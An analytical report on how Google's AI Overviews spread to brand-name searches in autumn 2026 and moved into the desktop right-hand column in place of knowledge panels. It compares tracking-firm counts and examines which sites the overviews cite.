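# Google's AI Overviews for brand searches and their move to the right-hand column

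## Brand searches, knowledge panels and AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary that Google's AI models write in response to a search. It appears on the results page with links to its sources. A knowledge panel is an older feature of that page, a box of facts about a person, company or thing that Google fills largely from a database. Until recently, a desktop search for a well-known company's name usually showed a knowledge panel to the right of the links, while AI Overviews appeared mostly on searches phrased as questions. In September 2026 AI Overviews became far more common on searches for company and product names, and by early November observers were finding them in the right-hand column, where the knowledge panel used to appear.

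### The parts of a results page

Google's results page has two columns on a desktop computer. The main column, on the left, holds the links to websites. The right-hand column is narrower and stays empty for many searches. It appears only on desktop because phones have no room for it. When Google described its knowledge panels in 2020, most searching already happened on phones, where Google scatters the facts from these panels among the other results.

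Most of the main column consists of organic results, the unpaid links that Google ranks. According to Google's guide to the results page, an ordinary result includes the site's name and icon, a title that links to the page, and a snippet, a line or two of description. Pictures, videos and a list of related questions may appear between these links. Results also look different depending on the device, country and language of the search, so two people's screenshots of the same search may not match.

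Google often shows sitelinks below a company's own site in search results. These are links to other pages on the site, such as the shop or the login page. Google chooses them automatically, based on how the site's pages link to one another, and shows them only when it expects them to be useful. To remove a sitelink, a company has to take the page down or keep it out of Google's index.

Google used to run ads down the right-hand side of the page as well as above the organic results. In February 2016 it removed them from the right and kept them at the top and bottom, as Chew (2016) reported in *Google Has Quietly Changed How You See Ads On Its Site*. The change was worldwide, according to Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history*, with exceptions for boxes of product ads and for ads in knowledge panels. Google also allowed a fourth ad above the organic results on searches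 it considered highly commercial. A rival could still buy an ad above a company's own link but, apart from those exceptions, not beside it.

More recently, Google has begun to sell ads around AI Overviews. It has also begun to sell ads inside them for searches in English in twelve countries, including the United States. Advertisers can't request or refuse a place inside an overview (Rijo, *Explaining AI Overviews*, 2026).

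### Why people search for a brand

A brand search is any search that contains the name of a company or product, such as "Ikea returns". A bare brand search contains only the name, such as "Ikea", and is harder to interpret because it doesn't show what the person wants. Many people who type a bare name want to reach the company's website and find it quicker to type the name than the address. The industry calls these searches navigational. Others want to learn about the company, such as what it sells, who owns it or whether it is honest. A summary may help them, but people who want the website need only the link.

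Companies thought of these searches as safe, and the page layout gave them reason to. Someone who types a company's name has already heard of it. The company's own site normally comes first among the organic results, with sitelinks beneath it, and the side panel also links to the site. Bruce Clay's *What Are Sitelinks?*, an agency guide with data from around 2021, reports that sitelinks appear mainly on navigational searches and are associated with a click rate of 46.9%, well above average. The sitelinks probably explain only part of that rate, since most people who see them were already trying to reach the site.

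Early data on AI Overviews gave companies further reassurance. Ahrefs automatically records search results pages and sells the data. In mid-2025, Stox's *Insights From 55.8M AI Overviews Across 590M Searches* classified the 24.8 million US search phrases for which Ahrefs had an AI Overview on file. Of these, 97.7% were informational and only 1.23% navigational, though a phrase could count as both. Phrases containing a brand made up 20%, less than their normal share of searches. Short phrases, such as a company name alone, were also under-represented.

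Those percentages describe the searches that had overviews. They don't give the chance that a search for a company's name would produce one, which is what companies care about. About a fifth of the 24.8 million phrases with overviews, or about five million, were brand searches, so brand searches were never free of the summaries. Navigational searches were the group mostly spared, with roughly 300,000.

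### Knowledge panels

Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, the database behind the panels, in 2012. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, gives the example of a search for "taj mahal", which could mean the monument, a Grammy-winning musician, a casino in Atlantic City or the nearest Indian restaurant. Matching words alone doesn't distinguish between these meanings. The Knowledge Graph gives each meaning a separate entry, called an "entity", with facts and links to other entities. Marie Curie's entry, for example, links to those of her husband and children. Google's slogan for this was "things, not strings". Company names need the same treatment, since Apple, Amazon and Shell also have other meanings.

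At launch the database held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts and relationships, some of them from Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and Freebase, an open database of structured facts. By 2020 it held, by Google's count, 500 billion facts about five billion entities, drawn from hundreds of sources. Google says it licenses some of the data, such as sports scores, stock prices and weather forecasts. Other facts come from the people and organisations the entries describe, who can claim their panels and suggest changes.

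A panel has room for only a few of these facts, and in 2012 Google chose them by looking at what people in general had been asking about each subject. Searchers wanted to know about Charles Dickens's books and Frank Lloyd Wright's buildings, so the panels showed those. For Tom Cruise, Google estimated that the facts it showed answered 37% of the searches people made next. Panels were therefore already answering questions on the results page twelve years before AI Overviews.

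A knowledge panel usually contains a name with a short label, a longer description, pictures, key facts, and links to the official website and social media accounts. For a company, the key facts tend to include the founding date, the headquarters, the chief executive and, if it is listed, the share price. The description is the only continuous prose in the panel, and it is often an extract from Wikipedia.

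Google generates knowledge panels automatically once the open web holds enough information about a subject, so companies cannot order one, and a small or new firm may have none. Automated systems also control when, where and how a panel appears, and Google warns that an existing panel may stop showing. It adds that this "isn't something we can or would influence". Since Google owns the systems, it seems to mean that its staff do not switch individual panels on and off.

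Shops, restaurants and other businesses that serve customers at a particular place or within a set area have a Business Profile, which looks much like a knowledge panel but is managed directly by the owner, including the opening hours. Google's *About knowledge panels* treats the two as separate products.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google first decides whether to write an overview for a search. According to its public help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, one appears when Google's systems determine that generative AI "can be especially helpful", for example when someone wants to quickly grasp information from a range of sources. Google's *AI features and your website*, written for site owners, says overviews appear when they add something to the ordinary results. Rijo reports that Google's material for advertisers refers to questions with no single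 right answer. An outsider couldn't use these descriptions to determine whether a given search qualifies. A search for only a company's name fits them well enough if the searcher wants to know about the company, but hardly at all if the searcher wants its website.

If the decision is yes, the model generates a batch of related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for site owners, Google gives the example of a search on how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing them. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, described the same mechanism on a company podcast, saying that the system splits a complex query into parts, retrieves results for each and combines them into one answer. Both accounts concern long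 or involved questions, and it is not clear from either how the process treats a single word such as a company's name, which has no parts to split.

Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from its index, the store of web pages it also uses for the organic results. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation or grounding, is meant to let the model use current pages as well as its training. To be eligible, a page must be in the index and able to appear in the organic results with a snippet, and its owner must not have opted the site out of Google's AI features. Google requires no special files or markup.

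One of Google's Gemini AI models then writes a response using information from the retrieved pages, whereas the older snippets copy a passage from one page. *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, by the search consultant Aleyda Solis, records that Google moved AI Overviews to a custom version of Gemini 2.5 in May 2025. Google has released several newer generations of Gemini since.

Last, Google attaches citations, which are links to pages that support the overview's content. Rijo notes that, by Google's own account, its models search for more supporting pages while generating the response, so the links can include a wider range of pages than the ten or so organic results below. A cited page may therefore agree with a sentence without being its source. The citations are good clues to where an overview's wording came from, but they are not a full record of how the model arrived at the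 text.

All of this is Google's description of its own product. Search Engine Journal inferred from Todorovic's remarks that the AI features run "an entirely separate retrieval layer" on top of the traditional ranking. Google's guide gives this little support, since it describes the features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". The two accounts could both be true if the extra searches are new but the existing systems answer them. The difference matters in practice for companies because, on Google's account, the work that gets a page into the organic results also makes it available to an overview.

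### From experiment to default

The feature started in May 2023 as Search Generative Experience, an experiment that users had to sign up for. Google renamed it AI Overviews and launched it to the US public in May 2024. Within days, its summaries included advice to use glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, which according to Rijo came from an old forum post. In October 2024, Google extended the summaries to more than a hundred additional countries and territories and expected them to reach over a billion people a month (Google, 2024).

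In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users, the latest company figure. This reflects how many people are shown AI Overviews more than how many want them, because users cannot turn the feature off. They can only select a filter, after searching, that leaves only web links. Pichai also gave a figure of over one billion for AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. The two figures cannot simply be added, because Google has not disclosed how far the audiences overlap, as EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* points out. In July, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had recently joined the two products into one search experience.

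### Stored facts and new prose

Google describes both AI Overviews and knowledge panels as core features of Search on its help page, but they are quite different for a company that finds an overview where its panel used to be. A panel displays facts stored in Google's database, such as the company's founding date, which stay the same from one search to the next until a person or an automatic update changes them. An overview is prose that a model writes from the pages the search finds. It can draw on reviews, forum threads and news, and it can describe a company's reputation as well as its address.

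Panels and overviews overlap somewhat. Panels contain a little prose, and Google allows its AI responses to include product listings and business details that companies supply. Both can be wrong, but a wrong date in a panel is an entry that someone can find and replace. An overview can run two companies together or state a complaint as a fact even when every page behind it is accurate. Google warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to try several versions of their question.

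## What changed on the results page

At the end of September 2026, a Google search for a large company's name often produced an AI Overview in the main column, usually partway down the organic results. By the end of October, many of these overviews had moved to the right-hand column. Google did not announce the change. The evidence comes from screenshots posted by a few people who watch the results page closely.

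### The first reports

The earliest dated report is a post on X by David McSweeney on 31 October. He wrote that Google seemed to have changed the layout for branded searches, and that the overviews were now "generally in a right panel on desktop", though "in some cases further down the page". He said he might have missed the change earlier and was also seeing other variations.

A couple of days later, Chris Long, who had also pointed out the September rise in overviews for brand searches, posted about the same change. He described an AI Overview in the right column "instead of a Knowledge Panel".

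On 2 November, Barry Schwartz, editor of the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, brought the two posts together in *Google AI Overviews For Brands Move To Right Column* (Schwartz, 2026). He wrote that Google had moved the overviews for "many brand-related keywords" out of the main column, where they used to appear at the top or in the middle. He published screenshots of searches for Apple, Zillow, Coca-Cola, Google and his own site. The next day, Rijo (2026) described the same screenshots in detail in *Google moves AI Overviews for brand searches out of the main results*, published on PPC Land, his news site about online advertising.

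Rijo worked from Schwartz's pictures, so their two articles report the same observations. McSweeney and Long each posted separate sightings of the new layout, so it was not limited to one person's browser. None of them counted how many brand searches it affected.

Google probably moved the overviews to the right-hand column between 29 September and 31 October, perhaps gradually, though the reports don't give an exact date. Schwartz tried several brand names on 29 September and found most of the overviews in the main column. McSweeney saw them on the right on 31 October.

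### A search for Apple

Apple is the only company that appears in Schwartz's screenshots from both September and November, which makes it the one direct comparison.

The September overview for Apple was a block of prose with citations. According to Rijo, it described Apple as "a major American technology company headquartered in Cupertino, California" and cited Wikipedia. A section headed "Company Overview" gave the founding year, 1976, and named John Ternus as chief executive, with Bloomberg as the source.

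Rijo places this overview at the top of the main column, directly under the search box, which is almost certainly a misreading of the screenshot. Schwartz (2026) first published the image on 30 September in *Google AI Overviews Showing For Many Large Brand Names*, where he listed Apple among his mid-page examples and explained that he had scrolled down to capture them. He reused it in November as the "before" picture. Google's search box stays at the top of the window as the reader scrolls, so a screenshot from halfway down the page can easily look like one from the top.

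Apple's website was probably already first in the main column before the move, since Schwartz found in September that most overviews sat below the company's own link or even lower. For Apple, the move removed a block of AI text from further down the column. Rijo describes a larger change, writing that the brand's own website "gets the main column back", and according to a caption on his article, the move gave Apple's site the top spot. The move would have made more difference to Adobe, the only one of Schwartz's nine illustrated examples whose overview was at the top. Schwartz's November article has no picture of Adobe's new page.

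In the November screenshot, the main column opens with apple.com and sitelinks for the iPhone, the iPad, the store, the newsroom and the watch. The right-hand column contains a panel labeled "AI Overview".

After the company's name, the panel resembles a shop listing, with a rating of 4.6 from about 12,000 reviews, a "Top Quality Store" badge and pictures of products. It also lists free delivery on most purchases, free returns within 14 days, and several payment methods, including PayPal. A button leads to www.apple.com, so the page now links to Apple's site from both columns.

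The generated text comes below all this. It begins "Apple Inc. is a multinational technology company headquartered in Cupertino, California" and breaks off mid-sentence, with a "Show more" button to expand it. Rows of facts appear under the text, including a customer service number and the names of the founders, Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne.

The opening sentence is much the same as in September. The small differences in wording may have nothing to do with the move, because Google's model can phrase the same facts differently each time. The bigger change is that the prose takes up less of the space. In September it was the body of the overview, and in November it was a few lines between a shop listing and a list of facts. People who don't press "Show more" see only part of one sentence. The chief executive's name had its own line in September but is not among the facts that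 Rijo lists from the new panel.

Readers could also mistake the rating for a score for Apple's products or for Apple itself, because it appears at the top of a panel about the whole company. The badge beside it suggests that the rating measures Apple as an online shop, on matters such as delivery and returns.

### Zillow, Coca-Cola, Google and Search Engine Roundtable

The search for Zillow, an American property-listings company, follows the same pattern. Zillow's own site comes first in the main column, and the overview on the right describes it as a "Real estate company". The overview's rows of facts are all about people. They list Jeremy Wacksman as chief executive, a post he has held since August 2024, and the presidents as Lloyd Frink, who founded the company with Rich Barton, and Susan Daimler. Rijo mentions no delivery or returns terms, as one would expect for a company that doesn't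 ship goods.

For "coca cola", the short label is "Carbonated soft drinks", so Google took the search to be about the drink, not the corporation. The text cites Wikipedia and says that the pharmacist John Stith Pemberton invented Coca-Cola in Atlanta in 1886. It also calls Coca-Cola "globally iconic", which shows how the tone can differ from a list of stored facts. A separate row gives the date as 8 May 1886 and cites the Library of Congress website. An investor or job applicant who types the name would therefore see a description of the drink first.

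A search for Google's own name may not have had an overview to move. On 30 September Schwartz reported that almost every large brand name seemed to produce an AI Overview except Google's own and those of news publications, "for now". By 2 November a search for "google" produced one in the right-hand column that described "Google LLC" as a multinational technology corporation.

By then, the exception for news publications also had at least one gap, because Search Engine Roundtable, a news site, had an overview. That overview may not have been new, since Schwartz had not said in September whether he tried his own site's name. But the Google example shows that overviews reached at least one additional famous name in the same weeks that they moved to the right-hand column. Anyone comparing the page before and after has to allow for both changes.

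### Whether the panel was replaced or merged

The first observers disagreed slightly about what happened to the knowledge panel. Long wrote that the overview appeared instead of it, and Schwartz concluded that Google was "essentially replacing brand knowledge panels with AI Overviews". Rijo wrote that Google had compressed the old overview, moved it sideways and merged it with the shopping information and facts previously shown in the panel.

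Text written by a model has replaced the knowledge panel's description, which was often an extract from Wikipedia. Wikipedia may still be one of the sources. The heading has also changed to the overview's label. Most of the panel's other familiar parts still appear in at least one example: the name, the short label, the pictures, the link to the official website and the key facts.

In the merged version, a single label, "AI Overview", covers different kinds of material. The founders' names and the customer service number look like database entries, and the delivery terms look like information that a shop supplies. The label doesn't distinguish these from the sentences that the model wrote. Citations don't either, since the date row in the Coca-Cola panel links to a web page just as a generated sentence would.

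AI-written text had appeared in this part of the page before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knowledge Panel AI Overview With Reference Links* (April 2025) reported that Google had been using AI to write parts of knowledge panels for some time and had now begun to show its references. The example was a search for Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. His panel had an "Overview" section, which listed Wikipedia and three other sources and had a link that opened a longer version. The AI text was then one section of a knowledge panel, whereas in the brand layout of November 2026 the panel's facts are part of an AI Overview.

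### Earlier tests on the right-hand side

Google had tested parts of this layout before. In May 2025, a user posted screenshots of an AI Overview on the right side of the page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overviews On Right Hand Side (Local?)* (2025). The publication could not reproduce the result in any browser and was unsure whether the test was limited to searches for local businesses.

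A second test came closer to the eventual design. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overview With Knowledge Panel* (September 2025) describes a format Brodie Clark found, in which an overview seemed to include features of a knowledge panel. It had no "AI Overview" label, and the cards on its right side were stacked rather than listed as in the usual version. Again the site could not reproduce it. Google was probably showing both tests to only a few people.

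On 17 September 2026, *Google Local Knowledge Panel Now An AI Overview* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was testing a change that turned local business panels, which display a firm's Business Profile, into AI Overviews. The test panels had the label "AI Overview" at the top and a "Show more" button that opened a chat interface like that of AI Mode. Six weeks later, Apple's panel in the brand layout had the same label and a button with the same name.

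A week later, Google was testing a new position for overviews on hotel searches. Lluc Penycate posted screenshots showing the overview below the hotel's knowledge panel, at the bottom right of the desktop page, and one showing the test on a phone (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Hotel AI Overviews On Side Panel*). When Schwartz searched for a hotel himself, he still saw the overview at the top of the page. He thought the test might be connected with the change to local business panels.

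In the hotel test, Google put the overview in a similar position to the later brand layout, but it kept the hotel's knowledge panel and added the overview below it. For local businesses, it put the AI label on the panel itself, as it later did for Apple. The two tests show that Google was working on both the position and the combined format in September, but not that it had already decided to use them for company names.

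### The layout since November

The new layout was still in place a month later. On 2 December, Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google AI Overviews For Brands & Its Reputation Management Issue* that overviews for brand names appeared often and "almost always show up on the right side". This is stronger than McSweeney's "generally" at the end of October, but both are observers' impressions rather than counts. The article includes new screenshots for Zara, Lululemon, Google and Search Engine Roundtable, among others. Some overviews now had a section on the company's reputation, and the search marketer Jonas Sickler said these sections had become more frequent.

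Google made several other changes to Search in November. Schwartz's monthly summary, *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026), lists a core update (a broad change to the ranking systems) and an upgrade to a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen that he considered Google's biggest search update. Google also added a collapsible sidebar to encourage people to use AI Mode, a separate feature from the panel beside brand results. The brand layout stayed in place throughout, so it looks less like a short experiment than it did in the first week. The text inside the panels may well have changed, though, so the early November screenshots are not a reliable guide to the current wording.

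Rijo found no announcement, help-page update or statement from a Google representative about the move, and he noted that the company had not said whether the layout was a test or permanent. Schwartz's December article cites no explanation from Google either. Google may have wanted to keep the main column clear for people trying to reach a company's website, or to stop showing two descriptions of the same company on one page, but these are guesses that the screenshots can't confirm.

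The largest gap in the reports is the effect on phones, which have no right-hand column. All five November examples come from the desktop page. If Google uses the combined panel on phones, the panel must go in the single column, and a position above the company's own link would matter much more to the company than one below it. Penycate's phone screenshot is weak evidence about a search for Apple or Zara, because it concerned a hotel and came from a test that kept the old panel.

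The reports also don't establish how far the layout extends beyond the United States. Rijo noted that every example in Schwartz's November article had its results set to the United States. Zara is Spanish and Lululemon is Canadian, but a company's nationality doesn't show where someone searched for it.

It is also unclear how many brand searches have the new layout. Nearly all the examples are household names, the companies most likely to have had a full knowledge panel already, and the reports don't cover small firms that never had one. Rijo's article cites an Ahrefs finding that 63 of 100 brands had overviews, but that figure includes overviews anywhere on the page, not only those in the right-hand column.

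## How often brand searches show an AI Overview

By the end of September 2026, most US desktop searches for a well-known company's name showed an AI Overview. Counts from that week range from 63% to 93% of names, depending on who counted and which names they chose. In July, only five of 98 names on one of those lists had shown one. All the published counts predate the first reports of the move to the right-hand column.

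### Brand searches in 2025

A year earlier, overviews on brand searches were fairly rare. Ahrefs' *What Triggers AI Overviews?* (2025) drew on 146 million desktop results pages from September 2025. Overviews appeared on 13.1% of the pages for searches containing a brand and on 24.9% of the others. Short searches also had few of them, with a rate of 9.5% for single words against 46.4% for searches of seven words or more. A bare brand search is usually both branded and short. For searches that Ahrefs classed as navigational, the rate was 0.9%. (The article's text gives 0.09%, but the counts in its table show that this is a misprint.)

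Semrush (2025), which also sells search data, reported that navigational searches rose from 0.84% in October 2024 to 10.33% in October 2025. These figures are almost certainly the navigational share of all searches that showed an overview, not the chance that a navigational search showed one, because Semrush's October percentages for informational, commercial, transactional and navigational searches add up to 100.

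The growth was still large. In January 2025, Semrush found overviews on 6.49% of more than ten million search phrases, and 0.74% of the phrases with overviews were navigational. About one phrase in 2,000 was therefore navigational and showed an overview. By the autumn, when roughly 16% of phrases had overviews, the figure was about one in 60.

Ahrefs put the navigational share at 0.1% in September 2025, a hundredth of Semrush's figure for the following month. Each company guesses a search's purpose in its own way, and Ahrefs labeled only 2% of its pages navigational. It is easier to tell whether a search contains a brand name, so the branded figures are a better baseline.

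Overviews can also become less common, so a high count in one week may not last. Semrush's overall rate reached nearly 25% in July 2025 but fell back below 16% by November. Brand searches may have had a similar reversal, since Schwartz noted in September 2026 that Long had reported overviews on them about two years earlier.

### Longer searches and bare names

Ahrefs published new figures on 2 October 2026 in Ryan Law's article *AI Overviews Currently Appear for 83% of Branded Searches*. The article uses two separate samples, a distinction that 日高 (2026) stresses in *ブランド検索の83%にAIによる概要、Ahrefs調査は米国・デスクトップ*, an analysis for companies that sell in Japan.

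The first sample consists of 232.8 million crawls of US desktop results pages between July and September 2026. A crawl is one automatic visit to a page. About 92.5 million were for searches that contained a brand, alone or with other words. The table shows the monthly averages beside Ahrefs' figures for the previous year.

| Month | Searches with a brand | Other searches |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.1% | 24.9% |
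| July 2026 | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| August 2026 | 65.1% | 74.7% |
| September 2026 | 73.3% | 78.3% |

The 83% in Law's title is the rate for a single day, 29 September, rounded from 82.91%. The average for the month was ten percentage points lower.

The share of brand searches showing an AI Overview rose by about 48 percentage points between September 2025 and July 2026, and by another 12 by September 2026. The first figure is approximate because Ahrefs may have covered a different mix of searches in the two years, but that probably explains at most part of such a large rise.

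Overviews also became much more common on other searches. Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* tracked commercial searches, such as those for reviews, prices and comparisons, and found that the share with an overview rose from 46% to 88%. In Ahrefs' data, brand searches showed overviews less often than other searches, but the gap narrowed from 12 percentage points in July to five in September.

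日高 found no explanation in Ahrefs' article of how Ahrefs decided which searches contained a brand, which matters for names such as Apple and Shell that are also ordinary words. The article also leaves out where in the United States the searches came from and whether the software was logged in to a Google account.

For the second sample, Ahrefs searched for brand names with no other words. It took the 100 companies and products in *Best Global Brands 2025*, a ranking by the consultancy Interbrand, and searched for each name once a week for 14 weeks. Five of the 98 valid results pages had an overview on 1 July, and 63 of 100 did on 30 September.

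In July, searches for bare brand names almost never showed an overview. A search from the large sample was about 12 times as likely to show one as a bare name from Interbrand's list. By the end of September, the rates were 83% for the large sample and 63% for the bare names. The extra words in longer searches probably account for much of the difference, since "Ikea returns" is closer to a question than "Ikea" alone.

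### The jump at the end of September

*AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026), by the tracking firm DemandSphere, gives the clearest evidence of when the change happened. DemandSphere checks brand searches every day, and for most of September about 27% of them had an overview. The share was 90.5% on 27 September and then stayed above 80%.

Google probably changed a rule or a threshold for brand searches, because the web and the reasons people search for companies don't change that much in a few days.

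The jump was much smaller in Ahrefs' large sample. If the rate there was 83% for the last four days of September and the crawls were spread evenly over the month, the average for the first 26 days would be about 72%. That makes the late jump about 11 points, compared with more than 50 in DemandSphere's data. The two results are compatible if DemandSphere's list had a larger share of bare names, which had the most room to rise. DemandSphere's starting rate of 27% also lies between the rates for Ahrefs' two samples.

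Long had also noticed the change. He tested about 100 brands, including Reddit, Salesforce, Amazon and Adobe, and found overviews for 93% of them. Schwartz reported this on 30 September and cautioned that the list was small, but he had tried several names himself the day before and seen the same thing. Because he saw it on his own screen, the rise can't be just a fault in the tracking firms' software.

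### A thousand names, checked three times

Long's test prompted a larger one by SE Ranking, another tracking firm. Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches [Study]*, reported the results on 22 October. The firm checked 1,000 US brand names three times and found overviews for 827, 827 and 820 of them, an average of 82.5%.

SE Ranking's figure is almost the same as Ahrefs' 82.91%, but this is partly a coincidence. SE Ranking's figure is for brand names, while Ahrefs' includes longer searches such as "Ikea returns". The most comparable figure in Ahrefs' data is 63%, for the Interbrand list.

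In SE Ranking's test, 756 names had an AI Overview in all three runs, 114 had one in only some runs, and 130 never had one. The totals barely changed between runs because about as many names gained an overview as lost one. One check per name is therefore enough for a study of many companies.

A company can't rely on a single search to find out whether its name gets an AI Overview. In a typical run, about 175 names had no overview, but about 45 of these had one in another run. So a company that sees no overview in one search has roughly a one in four chance of seeing one if it searches two more times.

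Deda also found that the most searched names had overviews less often. The rate was 85.2% for names with fewer than 50,000 US searches and 63.3% for names with more than a million. One possible reason is that people who type a very famous name usually just want the website, so a summary adds little.

The 82.5% average counts every name equally, but people search for some names far more than others. One name with a million searches accounts for as many searches as 20 names with 50,000 each. The share of actual searches that show an overview is therefore probably below 82.5%, and it could be much closer to 63%.

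The US figures also don't apply to other countries. In Germany, SE Ranking found overviews on 40.4% of brand-name searches, about half the American rate. Ahrefs' figures cover only US desktop searches, although the title of Law's article doesn't mention this. 日高 looked for a Japanese rate in first-hand sources, found none, and advised companies there to keep their own records, including for searches on phones.

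### Why one count found 63 and another 93

The largest disagreement is between Ahrefs and Long. Ahrefs found AI Overviews for 63 of 100 well-known brand names, and Long found them for 93 of about 100 within days of Ahrefs' check.

Chance alone can't explain a gap of 30 points. If Ahrefs' 100 brands were a random sample of large brands, the 95% interval around its 63% share would be about 53% to 72%. This uses Wilson's method, which also works for shares near 100%. The same method gives about 86% to 97% for Long, well above the Ahrefs interval.

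However, neither list is a random sample. Interbrand's names are the top of a ranking, and Long chose his own. The intervals account for chance variation in sampling, but not for the ways famous companies differ from ordinary ones. Ahrefs' 63 is the number of names on that list that had an overview in that check, and even a perfect count of the list wouldn't give the rate for all brands.

The popularity of the names may explain Ahrefs' result. Many of the brands in Interbrand's ranking of the world's most valuable are also among the most searched, and SE Ranking found a rate of 63.3% for its most searched names. The comparison is only rough, because some valuable brands sell mainly to other businesses and attract fewer searches, and SE Ranking ran its checks later than Ahrefs.

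Long's result doesn't fit this explanation. His list includes Amazon and Reddit, which are among the most searched names, so it should have had a lower rate as well. Even if most of his other names were much less famous, his 93% is above the 85.2% that SE Ranking found for its least searched group. Deda describes his list as "enterprise brands", and Google may treat companies such as Salesforce differently from consumer brands, but none of the counts tests this.

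The exact day may have made some difference. DemandSphere's rate was 90.5% on 27 September, close to Long's, and its later figures were above 80%. If overviews peaked for a few days before Google cut them back slightly, Long may have measured during the peak. Going by DemandSphere's figures, that would explain about ten percentage points at most.

### Wrong results for tracking firms

Google's measures against automated searches could also have distorted the counts. Tracking firms load results pages millions of times a day, using home internet connections to look like ordinary users. *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google stepped up its blocking of this traffic around 11 September and began to return false results. DemandSphere's founder, Ray Grieselhuber, thinks the real target is AI companies that use Google's results to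 answer questions.

The false pages are hard to spot. *Poisoned Google SERPs*, by Nozzle, another tracking firm, describes complete, normal-looking pages on which Google has swapped the results for others. Nozzle detects them by comparing each page with the history of the same search. It analysed 29.9 million results pages and found swapped results on the first or second page in 22.6% of cases. The share peaked at 43.5% on 30 September, the same day as Ahrefs' figure of 63 out of 100.

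Firms can remove many of these pages if they look for them. AccuRanker, another tracker, got swapped results from Google on 40% of its first attempts to load a desktop page on 24 October. After its checks, 3.2% of the desktop searches in its sample were still affected. Ahrefs counted all 100 of its pages on 30 September as valid. Ahrefs may have caught and replaced any false pages, or they may have looked normal enough to be counted.

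It is unknown whether swapped pages still carry an AI Overview, so their effect on the counts is unclear. If they never do, Ahrefs' 63 is too low. Google would have had to swap about a third of Ahrefs' pages to reduce a true figure of 93 to 63, and Nozzle's rate for that day was higher.

Swapped pages probably explain only part of the gap. In Ahrefs' other sample, 82.91% of brand searches showed an overview on 29 September, so at most 17% of those pages can have lost one. If the Interbrand list had lost overviews at that rate, its true figure would be about 76% rather than 63%, still well below 93%. However, the two samples might not have been equally affected, and Nozzle's peak came a day later.

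They can't explain the September jump either. The blocking worsened about two weeks before DemandSphere's figures rose, and Long and Schwartz also saw the overviews.

### First on the page or further down

Ahrefs found that 48 of the 63 overviews in the Interbrand sample (76%) were in first position, and that the average position was 1.49. The other 15 must therefore have been in about third place on average.

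This conflicts with what Schwartz saw the day before, when eight of his nine published examples were further down the page. If three-quarters of brand overviews were in first position, a random sample of nine would have eight or more further down only about once in 9,400 times. Schwartz chose his nine to illustrate his point, so this isn't a fair test, but he described the same pattern in the other names he had tried.

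Schwartz and the tracking firm may mean different things by "position". Schwartz scrolled down the page and judged by eye. A tracking firm's software has to turn the page into a numbered list, and it may number overviews separately from the organic results. An overview below the company's link could then still count as first. The pages may also have been swapped, and an overview that belongs to a different search may well be at the top.

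If Ahrefs' first position means the top of the page, most of these overviews appeared above the company's own link, and moving them to the right-hand column gave many companies back the top spot. If Schwartz's examples are typical, most companies already had that spot before the move. His screenshots show where the overviews appeared for nine names, and he wrote that he minded them less in the middle of the page than he would above the company's link. Ahrefs' sample is larger, but its numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how it determined position.

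### Counting the new layout

No tracking firm seems to have published a count of how many AI Overviews for brand searches appear in the right-hand column. Rijo cited a figure of 63 out of 100 in November, but it can't serve as that count because Ahrefs did the check a month before the first dated report of the move.

SE Ranking's checks are the closest in time. They took place after Long's test and before 22 October, so some of the overviews may already have moved to the right-hand column. The firm's 82.5% figure doesn't separate the two columns, so it can't show how many had moved.

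It is also unclear how well the tracking firms' software records the new panel. A program that looks for overviews only in the main column would miss it, and one that recognises the old knowledge panel by its position might record the new panel as the old one. In either case, the published rate for brand searches could fall even if people saw as many overviews as before. A program that looks for the words "AI Overview" would find the panel, but would also count one that consists mostly of shop ratings and stored facts.

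Position numbers have a similar problem, since a panel beside the list has no obvious rank in it. A firm could rank it first because it is level with the top result, or leave it out. To compare figures from before and after the move, a reader would need to know which column each overview was in and whether the firm had changed its software in the meantime.

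## Where the text about a company comes from

About a third of the citations in AI Overviews for US brand names lead to the company's own website. For the most famous brands, Google cites Wikipedia more often than any other outside site. Many other citations lead to video, social media and review sites, where a company can post or reply but can't control what others write. Ahrefs and SE Ranking counted these citations before the first reports of the move to the right-hand column.

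### The sources of a single sentence

In the Coca-Cola panel that Rijo described, a single link to Wikipedia accompanies the whole opening sentence. An encyclopedia article can easily support the year, inventor and city in that sentence, but "globally iconic" is a judgement, and the link doesn't show whether Google's model found the phrase on a page or added it. Google cited the Library of Congress separately for the exact date.

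Google's September overview of Apple cited Wikipedia, and it cited Bloomberg for the chief executive's name. None of these four citations links to Apple's or Coca-Cola's own website, although both companies publish this kind of information about themselves.

Some of the facts may still have come from the companies. When Apple appoints a chief executive, it announces the name, and news organisations report it. Google can then cite Bloomberg for a fact that came from Apple. But Apple has little say over how Bloomberg words the fact or what else the article contains.

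### The sites Google cites most often

Ahrefs examined the citations in 57 of the 63 overviews it found for the famous brands on Interbrand's list. It counted how many overviews cited each site, excluding each brand's own. 日高 reproduces the results, and the table below adds who writes each site's material.

| Site | Overviews that cite it, out of 57 | Who writes the material |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 41 (72%) | Volunteer editors |
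| YouTube | 22 (39%) | Anyone with a channel, including the company |
| LinkedIn | 13 (23%) | The company on its own page, members in their posts |
| Yahoo Finance | 9 (16%) | Journalists and suppliers of financial data |
| Facebook | 6 (11%) | The company on its own page, users elsewhere |

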